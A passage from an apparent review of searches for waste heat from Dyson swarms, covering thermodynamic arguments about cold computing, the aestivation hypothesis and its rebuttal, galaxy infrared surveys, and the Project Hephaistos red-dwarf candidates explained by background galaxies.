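A colder swarm gives off the same total power at longer wavelengths, where a search designed for warm swarms may miss it. In *The G Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) set limits on swarms above roughly 100 K. They report that Lacki's 2016 limits apply only to galaxies completely enclosed at very low temperatures. A galaxy with very cold swarms around only some of its stars could therefore be covered by neither set of limits.

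### Which designs do best

Wright's 2023 analysis asks how builders should arrange a given amount of material around a star. For a complete shell that computes at the Landauer limit, the number of erasures per second is

r = (4/3) × L / (kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T\*),

where T is the temperature of the shell and T\* that of the star's surface. The last factor is the Carnot efficiency, the largest share of the energy that any heat engine working between those temperatures can put to use. The 4/3 appears because thermal radiation carries a third more entropy than the same amount of heat flowing between solid bodies.

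Since T falls as the shell grows, r rises only with the fourth root of the shell's area, and therefore of its mass. Doubling the mass raises r by about 20 per cent. Adding mass helps just as little if the swarm does something other than compute, such as keep a biosphere alive. By Wright's estimate, a shell at the Earth's distance can already use 95 per cent of the sunlight, and halving the remaining loss takes sixteen times the mass. Wright's earlier review, *Dyson Spheres* (2020), puts the limit for an infinitely large sphere at 99.9 per cent.

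Builders with little material should put it as close to the star as it can survive. For a single satellite, the ideal distance is about 1.6 times the star's radius, where most materials would melt. Moving outward would make the satellite more efficient, but it would lose far more by catching less light. Wright therefore expects waste heat in the near or middle infrared, or even in visible light, unless a star is heavily dimmed. A swarm built to capture most of a star's light would probably have some members shading others and still let a little light through.

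Wright also finds no benefit in Bradbury's Matrioshka brain for computing at the Landauer limit. An outer shell can use the heat from an inner one, but the total number of erasures depends only on the temperatures of the star and the outermost shell, so the inner shells take effort to build without adding any computation. Nesting helps if the computers operate well above the limit, so that the energy they need per operation does not depend on temperature. Five ideal shells at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 K could together do work equal to 3.56 times the star's output, because each reuses the same energy before passing it on. A lineage with imperfect computers would have a reason to build colder shells farther out, if it had enough material.

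These results assume that material is hard to obtain, and Wright warns that real builders would face constraints nobody can guess. But they weaken the idea that efficiency leads to invisibility. A lineage with one complete swarm and enough material for another would gain about 20 per cent more computation by enlarging the first swarm, but 100 per cent more by enclosing a similar star nearby. Unless its computation has to stay in one place, the better choice is to build many warm swarms, which are easier to see than one cold one.

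### Moving to the cold outer Galaxy

Several writers have proposed that advanced minds would have their own reasons to give off little light. But stars shine whether or not anyone lives near them, so each proposal also has to explain why nobody collects their light.

In *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, Ćirković and Bradbury start from the same relation between temperature and computing. The temperature of a solid body in interstellar space depends mainly on the starlight around it, which is weaker farther from the Galaxy's centre. In the outermost regions, computation per joule rises with the square root of the distance from the centre. They expect advanced civilisations to move there as compact, slow-moving stores of information, more like city-states than empires.

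Any machine that uses a lot of power would gain little by moving to colder surroundings, because its own heat determines its temperature. Surroundings equivalent to 15 K supply about six millionths of the heat that a swarm at 300 K has to shed. For a swarm at 30 K they supply about 6 per cent, and removing that heat would cool the swarm by less than half a degree. Only machines that use very little power for their surface area would gain much by moving.

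The density of matter also falls faster than the temperature. Doubling the efficiency requires going four times as far from the centre, but the density of ordinary matter falls by a factor of e about every 10,000 light-years. Between 65,000 and 260,000 light-years, it would fall by a factor of several hundred million. Ćirković and Bradbury accept that the supply of matter limits the migration.

Ćirković and Bradbury call fusion in stars "appallingly inefficient" because it turns only about 1 per cent of the fuel's mass into energy, most of which escapes. This seems like a reason to put out the stars left behind, or at least to collect their light. But they argue that managing the Galaxy would never be worth the energy and time, and that engineering on scales much larger than a planetary system will always be difficult and take a lot of resources. Their explanation for the unused stars therefore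 depends on doubting P4 and P5, and has little to do with the cold. They base that doubt partly on the absence of galaxy-sized engineering in other galaxies, which is the observation they need to explain.

The proposal was mainly meant to explain why radio searches near the Sun had failed. Ćirković and Bradbury expected that infrared telescopes could detect the migrants unless they tried very hard to hide, and recommended looking at the edges of nearby spiral galaxies.

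### Sleeping until the universe cools

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that old civilisations are mostly inactive. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the animals that sleep through hot summers. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the background radiation, now at about 2.7 K, cools as the universe expands. A joule saved for later can therefore erase more bits. The accelerating expansion sets a minimum temperature of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K, which the radiation will reach in about 1.4 trillion years. A civilisation that waited until then could do 10³⁰ times as much irreversible computation with the same energy. The mass-energy of the Earth would then support more computation than that of the whole observable universe could now.

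Sandberg and colleagues expect the practical gain to be smaller. In about 270 billion years, the background will reach 10⁻⁸ K, and below that temperature quantum effects cause more errors than heat does. A civilisation that woke then would still gain a factor of about 270 million by waiting.

The hypothesis assumes that some civilisations matured long before ours, can expand over large volumes, have solved their coordination problems, and can hold their territory. It also assumes that at least some of them choose to sleep and that their sleep is largely invisible. One objection is that a single wakeful civilisation would undermine the explanation. The reply is that sleepers would want their resources intact when they woke, so they would leave machines to stop anyone else from using up those resources.

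Sandberg and colleagues argue that the sleepers would have little reason to stop stars from burning. Over its lifetime, a star like the Sun loses only about 0.07 per cent of its mass as light. If the sleepers can eventually convert all of a star's mass into energy, they lose almost nothing by letting it shine. If they can only fuse hydrogen, the lost light is about a seventh of the energy available from the Sun, which is still small compared with the gain from waiting.

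The energy a star radiates is a small fraction of its mass-energy, but it can be large compared with the effort of collecting it. The Sun's lifetime output is equivalent to the mass-energy of about 4,000 Mercurys, and Armstrong and Sandberg had already argued that a swarm made from one Mercury could collect it. A civilisation that values every extra computation should want that energy, especially if each joule will support much more computation later. It would have to store the energy for hundreds of billions of years, perhaps as antimatter or by feeding it to a black hole. If such storage is impossible, the sleepers have a good reason to leave the stars alone. If it is possible, the hypothesis applies best to sleepers who do not mind a small loss.

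Some sleepers would be easy to see in other ways. Collisions between galaxies throw matter out of reach, so a civilisation that wanted to keep its dark matter might move its galaxy to avoid one. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that doing this over a billion years would release as much power as 500 trillion Suns. They take the absence of such manoeuvres as evidence against sleepers with that goal.

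### The rebuttal

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the thermodynamic reason for waiting. Sandberg and colleagues assume that a computer must shed its entropy by heating the background radiation. Bennett and colleagues point out that it can transfer the entropy to any system below its maximum entropy. One bit of negentropy, as they call the amount by which a system falls short of that maximum, is enough to erase one bit of error at any background temperature.

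Two blocks of metal at different temperatures are a simple example.

1. An ideal heat engine runs between the hot block and the cold one and produces work.
2. The work powers a machine that erases the computer's unwanted bits and moves their entropy into the cold block.
3. This continues until both blocks are at the same temperature. No energy has left the system.

If the blocks start at 400 K and 200 K, and each takes 450 joules to warm by one degree, they can be used to erase about 5.5 × 10²⁴ bits. This number does not depend on the background temperature, so waiting a trillion years would not change it.

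Waiting helps a civilisation only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up all the temperature differences within it. The only contrast left is then between its own warm matter and the cooling sky, and it does best to save this until the sky is as cold as it will get. The present universe, full of hot stars and cold gas, is far from that state. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling sky is another reason to take control of as much of the universe as possible, because even lukewarm, inert matter can later serve as one side of a heat engine.

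Their idealised model assumes engines that waste nothing, and they acknowledge that a more realistic treatment of the expanding universe might change the result. A civilisation that could not avoid heating the sky would still lose something by acting early. That loss would come from the limits of its engineering, whereas Sandberg and colleagues had claimed that physics itself made waiting worthwhile.

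The rebuttal also complicates P6. A civilisation that followed this advice perfectly would try not to radiate heat into space, since it could never recover the negentropy lost that way, so it might glow much less than an ordinary swarm. But starlight also carries negentropy away, so the civilisation would have the same reason to stop the stars from shining. Astronomers would see galaxies with dark regions where stars should be. Bennett and colleagues suggest, not entirely seriously, that dark matter might be how such a civilisation stores most of the universe's mass, with a few stars left burning as public art.

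### Small, cold minds

The physicist Frank Wilczek gave a different reason to expect minds to be inconspicuous. In a Wall Street Journal essay, quoted at length in Centauri Dreams' *Computation Between the Stars* (2018), he argued that the best quantum computers would work where it is cold and dark, and that the speed of light limits the size of fast-thinking minds. In a computer running at 10 gigahertz, somewhat faster than ordinary ones today, light travels just over an inch between steps. Parts that need up-to-date information from each other cannot be much farther apart than that.

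It is hard to make a computer small, cold and fast at once. A ball 3 centimetres across can radiate about 1.3 watts at 300 K but only a ten-thousandth as much at 30 K. Erasing a bit takes a tenth as much energy at 30 K, so the cold ball can erase bits only a thousandth as fast. Quantum computation can avoid most of this limit because its steps are reversible, but correcting its errors still requires erasure.

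Wilczek's argument limits the size of one mind but not the number of minds. The Sun's output could power about 3 × 10²⁶ of the 1.3-watt balls, and a swarm of them would look like any other swarm. Each could think quickly while exchanging messages slowly, as people do. To explain the unused stars, Wilczek would have to add that these minds do not multiply, or that they want to be left alone. A reader of Centauri Dreams objected that a civilisation consists of individuals, and one who tired of the others could leave and start using the stars.

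### Hiding

The dark forest idea is that civilisations stay quiet because anyone who reveals their position risks attack. Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, offer an unusual motive for staying quiet. They imagine a civilisation living on ships that travel so close to the speed of light that time on board passes 10,000 times more slowly than outside. Its citizens could cross the Milky Way in about nine years of their own time. They would also be very vulnerable, because at that speed a milligram of dust would hit with the energy of about 200 kilotons of TNT. A planet could go from its first farms to spaceflight in roughly one year of ship time, so a harmless neighbour could quickly become dangerous.

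Fear of being detected could explain unused stars better than a preference for cold does. A working swarm of starlight collectors is hard to hide, because cooling it doesn't reduce the total energy it radiates, and if that energy is beamed away, the swarm still dims the star. A civilisation determined to hide would have to leave most starlight uncollected, so the sky would look as it does now.

Hiding could explain the silence only if nearly every civilisation did it. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) observes that any such mechanism has to be extremely reliable, and that even the self-destruction of 99 per cent of civilisations would do little to explain the silence. Similarly, if 99 per cent hid, the other 1 per cent would still be visible.

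Defenders of the dark forest can reply that attackers keep the galaxy quiet by destroying visible swarms. Suppose a hidden attacker lives 1,000 light-years from a new swarm. The swarm's glow takes 1,000 years to reach the attacker, and a weapon takes at least another 1,000 years to arrive, so the swarm is visible for at least 2,000 years. If 1,000 civilisations had each built a swarm at a random time in the past five billion years, and each swarm had lasted 2,000 years, the chance of seeing any of them now would be about 0.04 per cent. Attackers could therefore keep swarms from being seen, but only if they were close to every builder. An attacker in the Milky Way would need at least five million years to notice and destroy a swarm in the Andromeda galaxy. So each galaxy we search would need its own attackers, all of them able to destroy swarms but uninterested in building them.

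### Signals that go out of date

Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, argues that advanced civilisations may be common and long-lived but recognisable only briefly. This argument is the first version of the detection-window model, in which faster technological improvement shortens the window. Garrett replaces the lifetime L in the Drake equation with the length of this window, τ_d. With optimistic values for the chances of life, intelligence and technology, the number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy is about 0.01 × τ_d.

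| Time for technology to double | Detection window | Detectable civilisations in the Galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | about 2,000 years | 20 |
| 25 years | about 500 years | 5 |
| 5 years | about 100 years | 1 |
| 1 year or less | about 20 years or less | 0.2 or fewer |

Garrett's best evidence is the Earth's radio emissions. From about 1930 to 1990, these came mainly from a few powerful transmitters that sent strong signals in narrow frequency ranges, which most radio searches still look for. Since then, they have come mainly from billions of weak devices whose signals are spread across many frequencies. An alien astronomer with a search like ours would have had about sixty years to notice the old transmitters. Garrett adds that searches will tend to find civilisations that develop slowly, because they stay detectable for longer.

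The model assumes steady exponential growth. Garrett lists factors that could lengthen the detection window, including expensive old infrastructure, deliberate limits on technology, and beacons built to run for thousands of years. The model is most convincing for signals that depend on a particular technology, such as radio broadcasts or laser pulses, because builders can replace these with something we would not recognise.

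It does not apply in the same way to waste heat, the dimming of stars or very large structures, which Garrett's follow-up paper treats as signs that last much longer than the window. A civilisation that replaced its radios every decade but kept using a star's output would still give off waste heat. Unknown physics would help hide the civilisation only if it provided a new way to get rid of energy. An unknown energy source would raise ε in the AGENT balance and therefore the amount of heat the civilisation had to shed.

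## What searches for waste heat have found

No search for waste heat has confirmed an artificial source. How much this rules out depends on what each search could have detected. A search of galaxies examines billions of stars at a time but can reveal only a civilisation that uses a large share of them. Searches of individual stars can reveal a single swarm if the star is fairly near the Sun.

### Early searches of galaxies

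In 1999 James Annis published the first limit on waste heat from other galaxies. He used known relations between a galaxy's brightness and its other properties. For example, spiral galaxies that rotate faster give off more light. Swarms around most of a galaxy's stars would block their light but leave the galaxy's mass unchanged, so it would rotate as before and look too dim for its speed.

Roger Griffith and colleagues looked for the heat itself in 2015. They used data from NASA's WISE satellite, which mapped the whole sky at 3.4, 4.6, 12 and 22 microns, and searched about 100,000 sources that appeared larger than points. Warm swarms would make a galaxy unusually bright in the two longer bands. The search found some odd objects, including spirals that are bright in these bands despite forming few new stars. But many ordinary dusty galaxies have the same infrared colours as a galaxy full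 of swarms. According to Curtis and colleagues, the limits from both searches therefore correspond to covering fractions of only about 50 to 80 per cent.

In 2016 Brian Lacki searched for the most extreme case, a galaxy completely enclosed and radiating at just above 2.7 K, the temperature of the cosmic background. No source in a catalogue from Planck, a European satellite that mapped the microwave sky, had the right spectrum. The search covered about three million galaxies and would have found an enclosed galaxy like the Milky Way out to about 2.3 billion light-years. If the signal would have been detectable in all three million, fewer than about one galaxy in a million is enclosed in this way, at 95 per cent confidence. Lacki concluded that Type III societies effectively do not exist in the observable universe, but his evidence covers only this extreme case.

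### Dust, starbursts and black holes

Dust is easy to mistake for a swarm because it also absorbs starlight and emits the energy as infrared radiation. All spiral galaxies contain some dust. In a starburst, a galaxy that is forming stars very quickly, the brightest young stars are still inside dusty clouds, so much of their light comes out in the infrared.

Active black holes are the hardest to tell apart from swarms. Gas falling towards the giant black hole at a galaxy's centre heats up and shines brightly. Dust around it absorbs much of this light, warms to hundreds of kelvin and can radiate with an almost featureless spectrum, as a swarm would. The galaxy M77 is an extreme example. When Curtis and colleagues fitted its total light with a model that allowed swarms, the best fit had swarms intercepting 18 per cent of the starlight, but a model with a black hole and no swarms fitted about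 as well. Fitting only the outer part of the galaxy reduced the figure to 10 per cent, within two standard deviations of zero. Swarms spread among the stars would not be concentrated at the centre in this way.

Astronomers can also distinguish dust from swarms by colour. Dust grains block blue light more than red, while the much larger members of a swarm would block both equally. Hydrogen gas emits a red line and a blue line, with a red-to-blue brightness ratio of about 2.86 without dust, and dust raises the ratio. A galaxy with a lot of infrared light and a low ratio would be hard to explain with dust. Curtis and colleagues tested this on simulated galaxies with half their starlight covered by swarms. A model without swarms predicted a typical ratio of 7.5, when the true value was about 5. Because the uncertainties were large, the test separated the two explanations by only about one standard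 deviation in any single galaxy, but it would work much better on a large group.

Other checks take more telescope time. Silicate dust produces spectral features near 9.7 and 18 microns, and carbon-rich molecules in star-forming regions produce bright bands, but a swarm would have a smooth spectrum. The total glow of billions of swarms should also stay steady, whereas the light from around a black hole can vary from year to year.

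### The current limits on galaxies

Two searches from 2026 set tighter limits than the early ones. Huang and colleagues used WISE data on about 20,000 nearby galaxies and reported upper limits of 1.7 to 2.9 per cent on the covering fraction of swarms between 150 and 600 K. They treated all the light at 12 and 22 microns as possible waste heat, without trying to separate out natural infrared light, and calculated the most that the swarms could be giving off.

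Curtis and colleagues, who have a competing method, object that Huang and colleagues did not subtract any natural light. That is a cautious choice for an upper limit, because a galaxy's waste heat cannot exceed its total infrared light. The other objections are stronger. Huang and colleagues divided the median limit for the whole sample by the starlight of a galaxy like the Milky Way. Half the galaxies have a higher limit than the median, and for a galaxy with a tenth of the Milky Way's starlight, the same amount of heat would mean a covering fraction of 17 to 29 per cent. Huang and colleagues also left out galaxies with the colours of starbursts or active black holes, which a galaxy full of swarms might share.

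Curtis and colleagues studied far fewer galaxies in more detail. They modelled the stars, dust and central black hole of each of 129 nearby galaxies together, using measurements in 24 bands from the ultraviolet to the mid-infrared. The visible and ultraviolet light shows how many stars a galaxy has and how much of their light its dust should absorb, which makes it possible to predict the galaxy's natural infrared glow. A swarm should add to that glow and dim the starlight by a matching amount.

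They ran injection tests to find out how small a swarm this method could detect, adding artificial signals to the data and checking whether the method found them.

1. They started with a model of a real galaxy and removed a chosen share of its starlight, from 0 to 50 per cent.
2. They added the same amount of energy back as the glow of a swarm at 300 K.
3. They fitted the altered galaxy twice, once with a model that included swarms and once with a model that did not.
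4. They checked whether the model with swarms was enough of an improvement to count as a detection.

With eleven covering fractions for each galaxy, this made 1,419 tests. They compared the models by the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of quantities the model can adjust, n is the number of bands, and L is the probability of the measurements under the best version of the model. A lower score is better. Swarms add two adjustable quantities, their covering fraction and temperature, which raises the score by 2 ln 24, or about 6.4. For a detection, the model with swarms still had to score more than 8 points lower. It could do so only if it made the measurements about 1,300 times as probable as the model without swarms did.

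The tests worked best on quiescent galaxies, which form few new stars. Most ellipticals are quiescent, and their faint mid-infrared glow comes mainly from dust around old stars, so it is easy to predict. Curtis and colleagues detected half the ellipticals at a covering fraction of 4 to 5 per cent and all of them at 25 per cent. For spirals, they detected about a fifth at a covering fraction of 15 per cent and half at about 20 per cent.

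None of the 129 galaxies showed signs of a swarm in its unaltered measurements, and the model without swarms scored better for every one. Markarian 273 came closest, but it is a merging system with an active black hole, where natural sources would be expected to be confused with a swarm. For 29 ellipticals and similar galaxies without a dominant black hole, the median upper limit on the covering fraction was 0.3 per cent. A detection would need 4 to 5 per cent, because adding swarms to the model takes stronger evidence than ruling them out. For galaxies with black holes deep in dust, the upper limits were as high as 50 to 70 per cent.

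The tests also give a limit on how common such galaxies are. If N of the galaxies would have revealed a swarm of a given size and none did, then at 95 per cent confidence the share of galaxies with such swarms is below

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

When the covering fraction drops from 25 to 5 per cent, N falls from 112 to 19 and f rises from 2.6 to 14.6 per cent. These limits apply to swarms near 300 K in galaxies like those in the sample, which Curtis and colleagues did not choose at random.

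A limit of 2.6 per cent does not rule out rarer cases. If one galaxy in 1,000 had a quarter of its starlight covered, there was an 89 per cent chance that this search would find none. The injection tests are also limited, because Curtis and colleagues made the altered galaxies with the same model that they used to fit them. The tests therefore cannot show how well the method would work on galaxies with kinds of dust that the model does not include.

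The tests also showed how astronomers could already have recorded a swarm without recognising it. When the model did not include swarms, it fitted the extra heat with a black hole up to 1,000 times as bright, or with star formation about 40 times as fast in the most massive ellipticals. Old galaxy catalogues may therefore be worth checking for quiet ellipticals that seem to have a powerful black hole but show no other sign of one.

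Curtis and colleagues plan to extend the search to about ten million galaxies that already have infrared measurements. Most of these lack some of the 24 bands. With only the bands from large surveys, the method detected no covering fractions below 15 per cent, but at 25 per cent it found about 90 per cent of ellipticals and 44 per cent of spirals. If the method could detect a covering fraction of 25 per cent in half of the ten million galaxies and found none, the limit would fall from 2.6 per cent of galaxies to less than one in a million.

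### Project Hephaistos

Project Hephaistos, a search led from Uppsala University in Sweden, looks for swarms around stars in our own Galaxy. Its first paper, by Matías Suazo and colleagues in 2022, combined WISE data with measurements from Gaia, a European satellite that records the positions, distances and brightness of stars. It covered stars up to about 16,000 light-years away. But as Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues explain in *Project Hephaistos – IV* (2026), it set only weak limits except on nearly complete swarms, because young stars wrapped in dust look similar to stars with partial swarms.

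In the second paper, from 2024, Suazo and colleagues searched about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years for any that were brighter than expected at 12 and 22 microns but showed no obvious sign of being young. The seven remaining candidates, labelled A to G, were all red dwarfs, small stars much cooler than the Sun. The data would fit swarms at 100 to 275 K that captured 7 to 17 per cent of the stars' light.

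Dust orbiting the stars was the obvious alternative explanation. Collisions between planets can produce an "extreme debris disk", which turns more than 1 per cent of a star's light into infrared. Astronomers have found many around larger stars, but the only known examples around red dwarfs also have hydrogen emission, a sign that the stars are young and gathering gas.

In *Project Hephaistos – III* (2026), Korn, Suazo and colleagues looked for such signs. The masses, sizes and surface gravities of the seven stars were normal for mature red dwarfs. The team took spectra of A and D, and of three weaker candidates, H, I and J, which had not been selected in 2024. Only candidate I had hydrogen emission, about as weak as in an ordinary active red dwarf. These results made a disk around a young star unlikely but did not explain the infrared light.

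The light might also have come from galaxies far behind the stars. WISE's resolution is about 6 arcseconds at 12 microns and 12 arcseconds at 22 microns (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so a star and a galaxy close together in the sky can look like one object. A very dusty galaxy might be too faint to notice in visible light but still outshine the star in the mid-infrared.

In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026), Ren, Garrett and colleagues tested this by measuring where the light is centred in each WISE image. The centre should stay on the star in every band if all the light comes from the star, but move towards the galaxy at longer wavelengths if a galaxy dominates there. They first had to correct for the stars' own motion, which for candidate A is about an arcsecond in 12 years.

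For B and C, the centre of the infrared light was on the star at 3.4 microns but 2.7 and 3.8 arcseconds away, respectively, at 12 microns. B's 12-micron light was within about half an arcsecond of a radio source, and near-infrared images showed another object 3.5 arcseconds from C. Radio sources also lie close to A and G. Detectable steady radio emission is rare in red dwarfs (about 0.5 per cent of one sample that Zackrisson and colleagues cite), so radio sources near three of the seven candidates suggested background galaxies. Sharper radio images had already shown that the source near G is an active black hole in a background galaxy, more than 5 arcseconds from the star.

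### What the James Webb telescope found

The James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) observed D and E in the summer of 2025. A swarm that fitted the WISE data would be no farther from its star than the Earth is from the Sun. At the distances of D and E, it would span about a hundredth of an arcsecond, far too small for JWST to separate it from the star, so the two would have looked like a single point.

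The images that Zackrisson and colleagues analysed showed a galaxy about an arcsecond from each of two candidate stars, D and E. The galaxy near D probably has an active black hole hidden in dust, and the one near E is a dusty starburst. Lines in their spectra had redshifts of 0.92 and 0.41, so the light left the galaxies roughly seven and four billion years ago. Star D supplied about 80 per cent of the combined light of star and galaxy at 5.6 microns, but about 10 per cent at 10 microns and 2 per cent at 15 microns.

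The case against a swarm is slightly stronger for D than for E. At 10 microns, D's star was as bright as a star with no swarm should be. Zackrisson and colleagues could not measure E's star separately at that wavelength, because a bright clump of the galaxy lies directly behind it. WISE also recorded about three times as much light from E at 22 microns as JWST did, and nobody has fully explained the difference. A swarm could not account for it, because the area JWST measured included the star and would have included the swarm's light.

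Suazo and colleagues had considered background galaxies in 2024 but thought these could explain only a minority of the candidates. They estimated that about 12 stars in a million have a suitably bright galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds. They applied this rate to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at both 12 and 22 microns, and so expected two or three chance alignments. But WISE may have detected some of those stars only because a galaxy behind them added to their brightness. Applying the rate to all five million stars gives about 60 alignments. Zackrisson and colleagues consider 60 too high, because other steps in the selection would have removed many of these cases.

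There may not be enough suitable galaxies. To explain all seven candidates, galaxies with dust-covered black holes would have to number at least 0.5 per square degree. Surveys of brighter galaxies of this kind have found 0.032 per square degree. Most of the candidates are about 2.5 times fainter than the cut-off of those surveys, and Zackrisson and colleagues think it reasonable that the number could be ten times higher at that level. That would be about 0.3 per square degree, close to the 0.5 required. Ordinary starbursts like the one behind E could account for the rest.

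The table gives the status of the seven candidates as of July 2026. The distances and fitted swarms are from Korn and colleagues.

| Candidate | Distance (light-years) | Swarm that would fit | Evidence of a background source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 470 | 8%, 138 K | Radio source about 1.3 arcseconds away | Probably a background galaxy, not confirmed |
| B | 690 | 7%, 275 K | Infrared light centred near a radio source | Contaminated by a background source |
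| C | 720 | 14%, 187 K | Second object in near-infrared images; infrared centre displaced | Contaminated by a background source |
| D | 690 | 16%, 178 K | JWST images and spectrum | Explained by a dusty galaxy |
| E | 900 | 8%, 180 K | JWST images and spectrum | Explained by a dusty galaxy |
| F | 860 | 17%, 176 K | None found | Unexplained |
| G | 820 | 13%, 100 K | Sharp radio images | Explained by an active black hole in a background galaxy |

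F is the only candidate with no known source behind it. This is weak evidence for a swarm, because Ren and colleagues had also found no obvious contamination of D or E before JWST observations revealed a galaxy close to each. Korn and colleagues now consider background galaxies the leading explanation for all seven candidates, as well as for H, I and J. Further observations are under way.

### What the searches exclude and what they leave open

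The galaxy searches exclude large engineering projects much better than small ones. The table shows how many objects would have revealed each kind of project if it were present, but none did.

| Project | Objects that would have revealed it | Search |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 to 80% of a galaxy's starlight turned into warm waste heat | About 100,000 | Griffith and colleagues, 2015 |
| All of a galaxy's starlight turned into heat just above 2.7 K | About 3 million | Lacki, 2016 |
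| 25% of a galaxy's starlight turned into heat at 300 K | 112 | Curtis and colleagues |
| 5% of a galaxy's starlight turned into heat at 300 K | 19 | Curtis and colleagues |

Radio surveys give a tighter limit, but only on civilisations that broadcast by radio. Lacki (2025), in *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations*, calculated that fewer than about one large galaxy in a million has a Type III civilisation that does so. This limit doesn't cover a civilisation that uses all of its galaxy's light without broadcasting.

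A great deal of activity could go unnoticed in a spiral galaxy. A covering fraction of 20 per cent in a galaxy as bright as the Milky Way would intercept about 8 × 10³⁶ watts, the output of 20 billion Suns, and Curtis and colleagues would have detected it in only about half of their spirals. Builders might also prefer dim stars, which are more numerous and live much longer than bright ones. Red dwarfs make up about three-quarters of all stars but give off only a few per cent of a spiral's light, so a civilisation could enclose every red dwarf in its galaxy without approaching the detection threshold.

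The limits from Curtis and colleagues also don't cover swarms colder than 100 K. In dusty galaxies, their method is weak at 100 K, where cold natural dust can be confused with a swarm, and at 600 K, where starlight and hot dust cause the same problem. In tests on 15 galaxies, they detected 300 K swarms in most of the dusty ones at a covering fraction of 25 per cent, but at 100 K and 600 K they detected swarms in hardly any of them below 50 per cent.

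A swarm colder than about 25 K gives off its heat outside all 24 bands. The model can then fit the same measurements with fewer visible stars or with more stars partly hidden by swarms. The motions of stars could reveal the hidden mass, but only if swarms blocked more than about 40 per cent of the starlight. PRIMA, a proposed space telescope that would observe from 24 to 261 microns, could help search for swarms colder than about 150 K.

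Most individual stars also remain unchecked for partial swarms. The five million stars in the 2024 Hephaistos search are about one in 20,000 of those in the Milky Way. Searches of other galaxies do not check stars individually, because each measurement combines the light of many stars. Even in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbour of the Milky Way, a complete swarm around a star like the Sun would be at least ten times too faint for the method of Curtis and colleagues to detect.

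Small probes are much harder to detect. Curtis and colleagues cite an estimate that humanity's solar panels in space give off about 40 megawatts of waste heat in total. They calculate that their method could detect energy use only if it were about 20 orders of magnitude greater.

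## What the absence of visible engineering implies

Astronomers have looked for galaxy-scale engineering and found none. How rare this makes the engineers depends on how often we would notice their work.

### A limit on a product

Let r be the average number of capable civilisations per galaxy that arose early enough for us to see the results. Let q be the chance that any one of them does something our searches would detect. In n galaxies, the expected number of detections is nrq. If each civilisation has an independent chance, the probability of detecting nothing is e^(−nrq), which falls to 5 per cent when nrq is ln 20, or almost exactly 3. A search that finds nothing therefore implies, at 95 per cent confidence, that

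rq < 3/n.

The 2015 WISE search covered about 100,000 galaxies, so its limit on rq is 3 × 10⁻⁵, where q is the chance that a civilisation turns most of its galaxy's starlight into warm waste heat.

Someone confident that half of all capable civilisations would do this can set q at 0.5, which puts r below 6 × 10⁻⁵, or about one capable civilisation in 17,000 galaxies. Someone who thinks q could be as low as one in a million has to allow for as many as 30 capable civilisations in every galaxy. Their limits on r differ by a factor of 500,000, even though both use the same search.

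Searching more galaxies in the same way would not show whether capable civilisations are rare or just hard to detect. Suppose that, under one theory, every galaxy has a capable civilisation, but the chance of detecting each is one in a million. Under a second theory, only one galaxy in a million has such a civilisation, but a search would always detect it. Under both theories, the chance of finding nothing is about 90 per cent after searching 100,000 galaxies and about 5 per cent after searching three million.

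The formula also assumes that civilisations go unseen for separate reasons. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* allows for a systematic failure, such as engineering on this scale being impossible or our being unable to recognise it. If s is the probability of such a failure, the probability of seeing nothing is

s + (1 − s) × e^(−nrq).

If s is 10 per cent, the probability of seeing no engineering in a universe full of capable civilisations never falls below 10 per cent, however many galaxies we search. Seeing none can then favour a universe without such civilisations over one full of them by a factor of ten at most. Many doubts about P4, P5 and P6 are of this kind, because they concern what minds want or what physics allows everywhere.

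To separate r from q, we need evidence that does not depend on huge structures. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (Crawford, 2026) suggests looking in lunar soil for microscopic fragments of alien alloys. Like the dust from Lacki's broken swarms, the finest debris from asteroid mining would escape into interstellar space. If one civilisation arose in the Galaxy each year and lasted 1,000 years, only about 1,000 would exist at any time, but some ten billion would have existed over the Galaxy's history, and their dust could still be drifting. If we knew how much debris each spacefaring civilisation would leave, a careful search that found none would put an upper limit on how many there have been, including those that never enclosed a star.

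### How long a frontier stays in view

Some expanding civilisations would be hard to see because they move too fast. Suppose one starts at a distance D and its frontier advances towards us at speed v. Its first light reaches us after D/c, where c is the speed of light, and the frontier arrives after D/v. We can see it coming for only

D/v − D/c = (D/c)(c/v − 1).

If a civilisation starts a billion light-years away and expands at 90 per cent of the speed of light, its frontier reaches us about 111 million years after its first light does. When that light arrives, the frontier has already covered nine-tenths of the distance. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, the delay is about 10 million years.

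A frontier that had already arrived would probably have prevented humans from evolving, so we could not be here to observe it. If the universe were not expanding and civilisations started at random places, a fraction (v/c)³ of those whose light could have reached us would already have arrived. The last column of the table is based on an assumed average of three civilisations that started near enough and early enough for us to see.

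| Frontier speed | Time in view from a billion light-years | Share that would have arrived | Chance of seeing at least one, if none has arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 9 billion years | 0.1% | 95% |
| 50% | 1 billion years | 12.5% | 93% |
| 75% | 333 million years | 42% | 82% |
| 90% | 111 million years | 73% | 56% |
| 99% | 10 million years | 97% | 9% |

The absence of visible engineering is strong evidence against slow, visible expansion but only weak evidence against expansion near the speed of light. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016) concludes that if very rapid expansion is easy, current surveys would probably find nothing even if advanced life had already rebuilt a substantial fraction of the universe.

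This explanation requires fast travel between galaxies, which is the least secure part of P5. A civilisation that rebuilt its own galaxy and stayed there would never reach us, so it would remain visible for as long as its works lasted. The explanation therefore doesn't change the limits on such civilisations.

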